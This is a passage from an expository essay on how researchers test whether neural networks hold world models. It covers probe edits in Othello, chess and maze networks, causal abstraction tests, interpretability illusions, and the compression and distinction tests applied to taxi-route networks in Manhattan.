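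For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five new moves. Of these moves, 92.0 percent were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5 percent were, mostly because the network kept moving that piece.

After the edit, only 85.4 percent of moves were legal on the real board, down from 99.9 percent. At least 6.6 percent of moves were legal only if the deleted piece was gone, for example because another piece landed on its square. Merely discouraging moves by the deleted piece could also have raised the score, but it wouldn't explain those moves. In one example, though, deleting a pawn also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct.

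Karvonen also found a direction in the network's activations for the players' skill, which is not part of the board position. When games began with 20 random moves, adding this direction raised the network's win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. From the normal starting position, adding it made little difference, but subtracting it cut the win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 percent. The network seems to represent the likely skill of the players who produced the text, as well as where the pieces are.

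Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, edited the internal representation of walls instead of pieces. Their networks received a list of connections between neighbouring cells of a maze, separated by semicolons, then a start and a goal, and had to write out the path. Some attention heads in the first layer combined information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon after it. To find features for particular connections, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. This is meant to separate features that a network stores in superposition, along overlapping directions.

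In a network nicknamed Terry, each connection had its own feature. Another network, Stan, used two features for each connection, a general one for semicolons and one for the particular connection. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with a single probe direction had failed. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the network's path go through the new gap. Switching off a feature to remove a connection worked less well, so there is better evidence that these networks use a connection's presence than that they can adjust when one is removed.

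Of these experiments, the one by Beckmann and colleagues on taxi routes tested perhaps the sharpest prediction. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. After the network had taken the taxi to X, they subtracted the direction for X from its activations and added the direction for T. The network then chose the move that leads from T to the goal in 93.0 percent of cases, compared with none without an edit and 8.0 percent when they used the directions of random intersections. They needed the random comparison because any large disturbance can change an output. The right move depends on both the position and the goal, so the edit had to replace the position while preserving the goal.

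### Swapping the carry

Experimenters can use an interchange intervention to test a whole algorithm, not just one direction. This replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the values that part had on another input. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and a researcher thinks it works as people do on paper, by adding the units, carrying a 1 if the sum is ten or more, and then adding the tens.

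In 23 + 45, the units make 8, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 68. In 17 + 38, the units make 15, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 55. The researcher runs the network on 17 + 38, saves the activations that are supposed to hold the carry, and puts them into the network while it works on 23 + 45. If the account is right, the units digit should still be 8 and the tens digit should rise from 6 to 7, making 78. That isn't the correct answer to either sum, so the network is unlikely to give it for some other reason. Other accounts of the same activations predict other answers:

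| What the swapped activations hold | Answer to 23 + 45 after the swap |
|---|---|
| The carry | 78 |
| The sum of the units digits | 75 |
| The finished answer | 55 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 68 |

All four networks might add perfectly when nobody interferes. *Causal abstraction* is the name for the relation the researcher is testing for, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to trained networks. Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the proposed algorithm, $Z$ the chosen activations and $C$ the carry. For every base sum $b$ and source sum $s$, it requires that

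$$N(b,\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)) = A(b,\ C \leftarrow C(s)).$$

The left side is the network's answer to $b$ with activations taken from $s$, and the right side is the algorithm's answer to $b$ with the carry from $s$. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm predicts what the network does both on ordinary inputs and under these swaps, as a mechanistic model should.

Real networks rarely match an account's predictions on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps on which they do. The informative swaps are those that should change the answer, but this share also counts the others, so it can make a bad account look better than it is. With random digits, the units produce a carry 45 percent of the time, so two random sums have the same carry 50.5 percent of the time. Swapping equal carries shouldn't change the answer, so a researcher who chose activations that no later layer uses would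 still score 50.5 percent.

The carry also doesn't have to occupy its own set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that performed its task perfectly but failed the test when the experimenters swapped individual neurons. The paper proposes distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation of the activations that places the variable on some of the new axes. The search adjusts the rotation until swaps along those axes produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. This makes the method powerful, but its success is partly a result of the search. Testing the rotation on new pairs of inputs helps but doesn't show how the edit produced the right answer.

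### A path that opens only during the edit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can have the predicted effect by a route the network never normally uses. Their smallest example takes a number $x$ and returns it. It has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

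Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and swaps in information from a run on 5. Swapping $h_3$ makes the output 5, as it should. But the experimenter could instead swap along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the edit adds 2 to each unit. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the predicted result, so the experimenter may conclude that the network sends $x$ through this direction. In fact, the edit used information about $x$ from $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, to change $h_2$, which affects the output but doesn't normally carry $x$.

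Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John hand over some milk, GPT-2 usually names "Mary" as the person who gets it. Earlier research had traced this to a signal about the position of the repeated name, and found no significant role for the feedforward network in layer 8. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to carry the signal. Swapping activations along that direction reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's scores by 46.7 percent, but swapping *all* the hidden activations of that feedforward network increased the lead by 8 percent. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent.

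The same kind of correction weakened the effect of a direction in the residual stream much less. This direction reduced the lead by 140.7 percent before the correction and 127.5 percent after it. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that "John" came out ahead on average. The residual stream direction changed the answer in 74.8 percent of cases, compared with 4.2 percent for the feedforward direction.

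Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the correction to $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees is responsible for the output. The output depends on $2h_2 + h_3$, so part of the direction of $h_3$ can't affect it. When that part is removed, the swap produces 1.8 instead of 5. Used as a test, the correction therefore rejects the right answer in the example that introduced it. They also regard a rate of 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything, since their own study of another language model got about 85 percent. They see these cases as facts about how networks spread information over many units, and consider "illusion" the wrong word.

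Wu and colleagues are right that the correction can't define a misleading edit. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the axes of the small example makes the "illusory" direction the one that produces the output. They doubt that this argument applies to the GPT-2 case, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the network.

In the small example, ordinary inputs produce only states of the form $(x, 0, x)$. Swapping $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but this is harmless because the mismatch is in $h_1$, which affects nothing. The state (3, 2, 1) is a problem because its effect comes from $h_2 = 2$, a value that never occurs in use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many editing methods often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless,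 or it can activate dormant circuits that seem to confirm the researcher's account. Leaving the natural range doesn't by itself discredit an edit, but the researcher needs to know whether the edit's effect depends on it.

The edits to impossible Othello boards probably left that range too, but a dormant path is a poor explanation of why they worked. The probes were fitted to boards, not to the outputs that the edits were meant to produce. Each edit also had to yield the right set of legal moves for its own board, whereas the GPT-2 test involves a choice between only two names. A path that no game used would have to follow the rules of Othello even though training had not shaped it to do so.

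### Any network, any algorithm

In the carry test, the researcher chooses which activations count as the carry, and distributed alignment search also lets the researcher rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under fairly weak assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and some setting of its activations must lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

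The proof works because such a mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. The activations identify the two inputs in a swap, so the mapping can be built to send each swap to activations that happen to produce the answer the algorithm predicts. A researcher could therefore appear to show that a network with a memorised table of sums uses a carry.

Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used the task about Mary and John, and an algorithm that keeps track of the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched the Pythia language models perfectly even when the models had random parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but the match was nearly perfect throughout training. With linear mappings, the match improved roughly as the model did.

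This is a stronger form of Newman's objection. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive theory, a physical system can count as running almost any computation. Many philosophers assumed that requiring the right causes and effects would block such arguments. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if there are no limits on the mapping.

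Limits on the mapping help, as they did with probes, although there is no agreed way to choose them. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. The theorem also shows only that a mapping exists, not that someone can learn it from examples and use it on new ones. A mapping that Sutter's team fitted on one set of names failed on new names. In the carry example, a researcher could fit the mapping on sums without any sevens and test it on sums with them. If the mapping still predicts the answers, it is much less likely to have merely memorised its examples.

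### When an edit does nothing

A failed edit is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a state, because the researcher may have edited the wrong thing. Suppose one unit holds $s + n$ and another holds $n$, where $s$ is the state and $n$ is a small unrelated quantity. A linear probe can read $s$ perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first. Now suppose the later layers use only the sum of the two units, $s + 2n$, so the output depends on $s$. Moving the activations along the probe's weights raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum stays the same, so the edit doesn't change the output even though the network uses $s$.

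*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) documents this problem in trained networks. In Llama-2, editing along an unregularised linear probe left the loss at 13.7, the same as without editing. Editing along a ridge probe, with its penalty chosen by how well the edits worked, cut the loss to 7.1. The unregularised probe had overfitted, which a test on held-out examples would have shown. Such a test would not have revealed the problem in a second experiment, based on a hidden Markov model (an unseen state that changes at random and generates visible symbols). There, the unregularised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data, but editing along it still had almost no effect.

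In the taxi experiment too, editing the network's internal state along directions from linear probes moved the taxi in at most 59 percent of cases. Anyone who had tried only those edits would have underestimated how much the network relies on its internal representation of the taxi's position. The best direction for reading a state can be useless for changing it, and vice versa.

### Pearl's three levels

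The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence at one level doesn't settle questions at the next. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to compare what interpretability researchers claim with what their evidence supports.

- *Association* asks whether two things vary together. A probe can show that Othello-GPT's activations predict the board.
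- *Intervention* asks what happens when someone changes something. The edits show that changing the represented board changes the moves, on average, over the boards tested.
- *Counterfactual* questions concern a single case. In this particular game, would the network have ranked F5 as highly if it had represented the disc on E6 as white?

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If an edit at some layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can justifiably say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. The result doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on a new kind of attack. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers who study circuits often make this jump, concluding that a set of components is the key to a behaviour because removing them changes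 that behaviour on the test prompts.

They also say that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without controlled data. An experimenter can rerun a network, unlike a patient, on exactly the same input with one thing changed, but it is hard to specify that change. Testing the effect of the disc on E6 requires activations that differ only in that disc's colour, and Karvonen's blurred pawns show how easily an edit changes other things too.

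Li, Hopkins and colleagues still tried to explain individual predictions. For a given position, they edited the network's internal representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always exactly those that made the move legal. This agreement with the rules is good evidence that the edits were specific enough to explain individual predictions. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy, but there is no simple rule to check that explanation against.

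### Changing the network and changing the world

Editing an internal state is an intervention on the network, so it tests the researcher's account of the network. It doesn't by itself show whether the network represents what would happen if something in the world changed, though researchers sometimes treat a successful edit as proof that the network represents causes and effects in its domain. A chatbot might correctly say that the Earth's year would be shorter if the sun were heavier, even though nobody knows which activations produced the answer. The taxi edit changed the taxi's position but not the streets. An edit like that can reveal a position the network uses even if the network cannot predict how closing a street would change the route.

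The Othello edits have a similar limit. Researchers changed the network's board and checked its legal moves straight away, so the results show that the moves depend on the board, but not that the network gets each new board by updating the last one. Nanda and colleagues point out that it can't do this one move at a time, since a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It may be closer to the program that recounts the token's whole history than to the counter, and an edit to a disc may not carry over to the next move. The edits also don't change the rules of Othello. Those rules never varied in the training games, just as the sun's mass never varies in observations of the planets, so no part of the network needed to represent them separately.

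The two kinds of change are most alike in the mazes, because the connections are part of the state. Switching on the feature for a missing connection corresponds to making a hole in a wall. Stan's path then changed as it should in 35 percent of cases. But Stan failed when the input described a maze with extra connections, because the list was longer than any in its training data and it had learned a separate code for each position in the list. Its later layers could sometimes use a change in the maze that the whole network couldn't process from the input. We would overestimate how well Stan handles changed mazes if we only edited it, and miss how much of its path-finding still works if we only gave it new mazes.

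## What do failures on unusual inputs show?

As Stan's trouble with extra connections suggests, a failure on an unusual input may mean that a network has a bad model of its world, or that it has a good one and something else went wrong. Two groups of researchers studied the same network, which gives taxi directions in Manhattan. The first judged from its routes that it had no coherent street map, and the second found a map inside it.

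### A city as an automaton

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat the world behind a sequence as a deterministic finite automaton. This is a finite set of states with a rule that, for every state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as illegal. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links, each running in one of eight compass directions. A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

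The researchers trained three networks on routes written as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end token. One network learned from the shortest routes for 2.9 million real taxi trips, another from 31 million routes that were shortest with imaginary traffic added, and the third from 91 million random walks. None of them received a map. Between places that had not been paired in the training data, 96 to 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

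### Why legal moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network accepts exactly the legal moves after every possible history, it accepts exactly the same sequences as the automaton. Checking next moves is therefore enough in principle, but a network can get nearly all of them right and still differ greatly from the automaton.

Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has room. Suppose a program always gives each column a probability of one in seven. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3 percent. In all those positions, every move the program suggests is legal, even though it has no information about the board.

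A better test comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. It implies that in the smallest automaton for a language, any two different states have some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Suppose the board has six rows and column 1 contains two discs in one position and three in another, with everything else equal and the other columns nearly empty. Any single move is legal in both positions. Four more discs in column 1 are legal only in the first, so a test must check four moves in that column to distinguish the two. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two boards that share roughly $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ legal sequences of 29 moves.

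### Compression and distinction

Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after the first history, keeping only moves that get a probability above 1 percent. The pair passes if every move in every continuation also gets more than 1 percent after the second history.

The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that separate them. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the network also treats as separating. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats as separating that truly separate the states. A network needs to pass both the compression and distinction tests. The Connect-4 program that ignores the board would get a perfect compression score because it always responds in the same way, but its distinction recall would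 be zero.

| Measure (2024) | Random walks | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top next move is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe reads the intersection | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Compression | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The random-walk network would pass the compression test every time if continuations were one move long. At full length it fails half the time.

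The distinction scores are unfair to the other two networks. A good predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so even a network with a perfect map would lose points for rejecting many continuations that the street map allows. The compression scores don't have this problem, because two histories that end in the same state have the same best way forward, so the scores of 0.10 and 0.05 are stronger evidence against a world model.

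Vafa and colleagues found the same split in the two Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. This agrees with the early editing experiments, which worked only on the network trained on random games.

### Detours and flyovers

To test whether low scores matter in practice, the researchers forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination in time. In the adversarial version, they used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93 percent of the time when they replaced half its moves this way, and 51 percent when they replaced three-quarters.

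The shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99 percent to 66 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its moves. (This appears to be the result that Quanta Magazine described in terms of blocked streets.) Its training routes average about 38 moves, so a 1 percent chance of replacement at each move leaves roughly 68 percent of routes with no detour. A single forced turn therefore seems to have usually been enough to ruin a route. Part of the reason may be that shortest routes never contain a wrong turn, so this network had never seen a history with one in it, whereas random walks contain many.

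Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes imply. They put the intersections in their true places and had an algorithm follow 6,400 routes along real streets. Wherever a route took an illegal turn, the algorithm added the false street that let it follow the most turns afterwards. The random-walk network's map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and flyovers that cross other streets. As a control, the researchers took routes from the true map, added random errors at the network's error rate, and got a much cleaner map. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

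The control rules out isolated misprints. After a misprint, the rest of the route still follows real streets, so one short false street can repair it. But the control doesn't rule out a driver who has a perfect map and loses track of the car's position. That driver's later turns make sense somewhere else in the city, and an algorithm that assumes the driver knows where the car is will have to invent strange streets to explain them. The reconstructed map is also a researcher's account of the network, and it can be wrong even though it fits the routes.

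### A map inside the network

For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the random-walk network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They then read the taxi's position on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6 percent of intersections, this reading was right at least 90 percent of the time. They used the same directions in the position edits described earlier, which usually redirected the taxi.

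The network also encodes streets. When the researchers passed an intersection's average activations directly through the network's final output step, they got exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4 percent of intersections. To find out where each street leads, they injected an intersection's direction, fed in a move, and checked which of 4,516 intersections gained most. The correct intersection gained most for 76.6 percent of streets. Linear probes, one for each move, picked the correct next intersection 89.2 percent of the time at intersections they weren't trained on.

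They could also tell whether the network updates its position after each move or works it out again from the whole route. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the positions stored at earlier moves cut the accuracy of the current reading from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Erasing the record of the earlier moves left it at 99.0 percent. So this network is more like the counter on five squares than the program that starts again from the first move, except that it uses several recent positions instead of only the last one. This requires some representation of transitions, because a previous position and a move determine the new position only in combination with the layout of the streets.

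Finally, the network has what the researchers call a goal compass, a circular pattern in its activations that encodes the direction of the destination. Forcing the compass to point north made the taxi head north. Removing it left more than 99 percent of moves legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 percent. The map and the compass therefore have separate functions, and a network could have either without the other.

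These results show much more than a successful probe would. The network has a structure that matches the intersections and most of the streets, and its output depends on that structure, which is roughly what Shea meant by an exploited isomorphism.

### Crowded directions

If the map is good, something else must explain the illegal turns. The network stores its intersections in superposition. Of its 1,600 available dimensions, 244 hold 90 percent of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions. The angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other intersection's direction averages 48 degrees, so when one of the two is active, the other looks about two-thirds as active.

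This is harmless while the signal is strong. In their repairs, Beckmann and colleagues restored the true position to a strength of 509 (in the arbitrary units of the network's activations). At that level the nearest neighbour is at about 340, a gap of 169. In one common type of error, the true signal had dropped to a median of 244, which leaves a gap of only 81. Noise in the position directions typically measured between 50 and 90, so it sometimes makes a wrong intersection the most active, and the network produces a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

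Many such slips cause no illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. In 2025 Vafa and other co-authors had treated this kind of grouping as a weakness, but here it usually lets the taxi make a legal move from the wrong place and recover its position a few moves later.

The signal weakens most on rides unlike those in training. The routes used to reconstruct the map joined places a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network made an illegal move on 8.5 percent of these rides. More than half of those errors came after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such positions make up 5.4 percent of all positions on the test rides, compared with 0.1 percent in training.

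The researchers tested this explanation by repairing the activations just before an illegal move. When a moderately similar wrong intersection had become the most active, clearing the noise cut the probability of illegal moves by 80 percent, and strengthening the true position cut it by 56 percent. Random edits of the same size reduced it much less.

### What a compression score of one half means

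Both histories in a compression test end at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, of which 94 failed the test, and could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both histories in every pair. The failures arose later, during the continuations, rather than from failing to recognise the intersection. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination from under 5 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

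The test is also very strict. A continuation often lasts 60 moves or more, so 30 of them contain around 2,000 moves. If violations were independent, one violation in about 3,000 moves would be enough to fail half the pairs. The result also depends on the 1 percent threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 percent, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and kept a distinction precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.97. Vafa and colleagues say that no threshold makes the network's model coherent, and a threshold far below 0.01 percent does destroy its recall, but a compression score of 0.79 gives a rather different impression from the 0.50 it scored at 1 percent.

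They also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either description. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. This version of the test tried just five further statements on each pair, so a low score here indicates a much worse failure than a similar score in the earlier version. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score implies that it contradicted itself on more than one statement in four. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a system can solve fully specified puzzles without handling partly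 specified ones consistently.

Even a very bad network can score well. Beckmann and colleagues trained another taxi network and tested it during training. After 200 steps, its compression score was 0.404, although fewer than 2 percent of its rides avoided illegal moves. It scored well because the two histories led to the same wrong continuations.

One alternative is to apply the idea to activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons, $N_1$ and $N_2$, that are active after two histories leading to the same state, and scores them by

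$$\frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}.$$

Networks that wrote out their intermediate steps had recovered the automaton behind their task, according to this measure and a matching one for distinction. These measures test the states themselves, separately from the difficulty of whatever comes next, but they don't show that the shared neurons produce the output.

Beckmann and colleagues still can't explain the whole score. They reran the 2024 tests, adding the true intersection's direction to the activations after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the share that survived adversarial detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. (Their detour test used many more rides than the original, which may be why its baseline is above 51 percent.) Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, so nearly a third of the pairs failed even with this addition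 after every move.

Newer networks make the gap more puzzling. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. When they replaced three-quarters of an ordinary next-token network's moves with random legal turns, it produced valid routes 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in 2024. A network that also learned to predict its own next activations reached 95 percent, and its reconstructed map had only scattered errors. Teoh and colleagues report compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71, but Beckmann's team, using the 2024 code, got 0.523 and 0.556 for the same networks.

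The smaller next-token network loses track of its position about a third as often as the original, but the two networks have the same compression score on the 2024 code. If the test mainly measured how often a network loses track of its position, the smaller network should have scored higher. Small differences in probability near the 1 percent threshold may account for some of the remaining failures, but nobody has shown this.

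### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. A student may fail an exam from nerves or pass it by cheating, so the result doesn't always show whether they understand the subject. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction without presupposing a mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that people usually apply the distinction to language models only to discount successes.

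A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. The test may also require some other ability. For instance, a model may do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities it gives to each. The model may need more computation than the test allows. Or a second mechanism may interfere, as when a network has learned a general method of addition but memorised answers still cause errors.

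*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) asks models to write out a chess position after a list of moves. It treats success as strong evidence of a structured world model but failure as inconclusive, since the model may only have got the format wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires but still assigns a higher probability to the right completion.

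This reasoning can excuse any failure, because someone who believes in a model's competence can always say that something interfered. Millière and Rathkopf therefore propose checking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it lies elsewhere, the failure doesn't count against the competence.

Applied to the taxi network, this check gives different answers for different abilities. The errors count against the network's ability to keep track of the taxi, because the directions that hold the right position on ordinary rides also hold the wrong position on long rides. They mostly don't count against the accuracy of its map of Manhattan's streets, because the same intersections and legal moves can be read and used on ordinary rides. The map is still partly responsible, since the errors happen because the network packs its intersections so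 closely together.

The repairs need the same careful interpretation. The experimenters worked out the right position from the taxi's actual moves and then strengthened it in the network, in effect giving the network the taxi's location. The improvement shows that the network can use its map when it has the right position, but not that it could have found that position by itself.

### The networks trained on shortest routes

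The good map belongs only to the networks trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three networks from 2024:

| Measure (2026) | Random walks | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 99.6% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Intersections where position edits mostly work | 94.0% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
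| Correct next intersection from a probe | 89.2% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 99.4% | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 18.1° | 25.8° | 23.2° |

The first row and the 2024 probe results were scored differently, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. The 2024 probes read the current intersection correctly more than 90 percent of the time in the same two networks, and that score was the share of all positions read correctly. The 2026 score was the share of intersections where accuracy passed 90 percent. A method that was right 85 percent of the time at every intersection would score 0.85 on the 2024 measure and zero on the 2026 one.

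The 2024 researchers trained a linear probe, whereas the 2026 team compared activations with simple averages. The 2026 team tried both methods on the shortest-route network and read 92.3 percent of positions correctly with a trained probe, but only 53.9 percent with averages. So this network contains information about the taxi's position in a form that a probe can learn to read. Yet editing along the probe's directions redirected the taxi only 20.5 percent of the time, and editing along the averages did so 35.5 percent of the time. Failed edits are weak evidence by themselves, but these are consistent with the low compression score and the collapse after a single detour.

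Neither the amount of training nor the size of the network explains the difference. The network trained on routes with traffic is as large as the random-walk network and processed nearly twice as many tokens. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained shortest-route networks for 30 passes through the data. A probe read the intersection correctly 92.6 percent of the time, but compression was only 0.108, and the best of their new training objectives raised it to 0.143. The kind of route is a more likely explanation. Training on shortest routes rewards a network for heading the right way along familiar streets. The network can do much of this without a complete map by using the compass, which works in all three networks.

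So the 2024 verdict still holds for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Its general warning holds too, because those networks gave good directions, passed a probe test and almost always made legal moves. For the random-walk network, the verdict is wrong about the map but right about the routes, which are unreliable when the destination is far away.

### A correct board and an illegal move

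Evidence from chess seems to point the other way. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess networks, the best of which made legal moves up to 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary games. They then had an opponent play legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. The opponent forced an illegal move in 97 percent of attempts against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded less than 40 percent of the time after a normal opening, but 86 percent of the time after 60 random moves.

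In another attack, the opponent tried to confuse a probe that read the board from the network's activations. When this led the network trained on human games to make an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe read. In those cases, the network's activations contained the information needed to rule the move out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation has little causal role in these networks. They add that the activation changes that would improve the probe's reading are almost unrelated to those that would improve the next move.

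This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the board from the last layer. After that layer, the network only converts activations into token scores, so it must already have done any work that uses the board. The board may well still be present in the last layer but unused there, even if earlier layers relied on it. In about a quarter of the taxi network's errors, too, the correct intersection was the most active, but weaker signals from wrong intersections added up to an illegal move. Editing the board in an earlier layer would show whether something similar happens in these chess networks. Karvonen's edits did change the moves of a different chess network.

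### When a failure counts against the world model

A network with a wrong map should make different errors from one that has lost track of the taxi's position. If the map lacks a street, the mistake should recur whenever a ride reaches that street, whatever route the taxi took. If the network has lost track of the position, the mistake should depend on the ride, and the network should handle the same intersection correctly on a shorter one. The random-walk network's errors mostly follow the second pattern. But for about 27 of its 4,516 intersections, the researchers did not recover the right set of legal moves, and the map may be wrong at some of these.

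A failure therefore counts against the world model when the error recurs at the same place, or when putting the correct state into the activations, by a method known to work elsewhere in that network, doesn't correct the output. It counts only against the network's use of its model when researchers can find the states and transitions on ordinary inputs, show that the output depends on them, and correct the failure by restoring the state. Someone who has only the network's wrong answers can rarely tell whether the model or its use is at fault. They can still conclude that the network is unreliable on inputs of that kind, which may be enough to decide whether to use it.

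The two diagnoses imply different ways to fix the network. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more rides that are already long and still far from their destination. If they are right about the cause, such rides should reduce the errors even if they pass only through streets that the network already represents correctly. If the network's map were at fault instead, the new rides would have to cover the streets that are wrong in the map.

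## What does adapting to new tasks show?

Kepler's laws give a planet's position on any date, but not the force that keeps it in orbit. Newton's theory gives both. So one way to test what a network has learned from one task is to give it another task that depends on the same world and see how much it can reuse. A network that predicts orbits by working out the forces should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces, while one that predicts orbits by continuing curves should get little help from its earlier training.

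Researchers usually test this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little further on a small new data set. A hundred examples are rarely enough to determine which rule produced them, so the outcome depends on the network's inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 implies, roughly, that all learners do equally well on average across every function that could have produced the data. A learner that does well with little data must therefore be biased towards the right functions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a network with a world model should tend to learn functions of the world's state. If the world is a board game, for example, it should tend to learn rules that give the same answer whenever the board is the same.

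### Coin tosses on a row of squares

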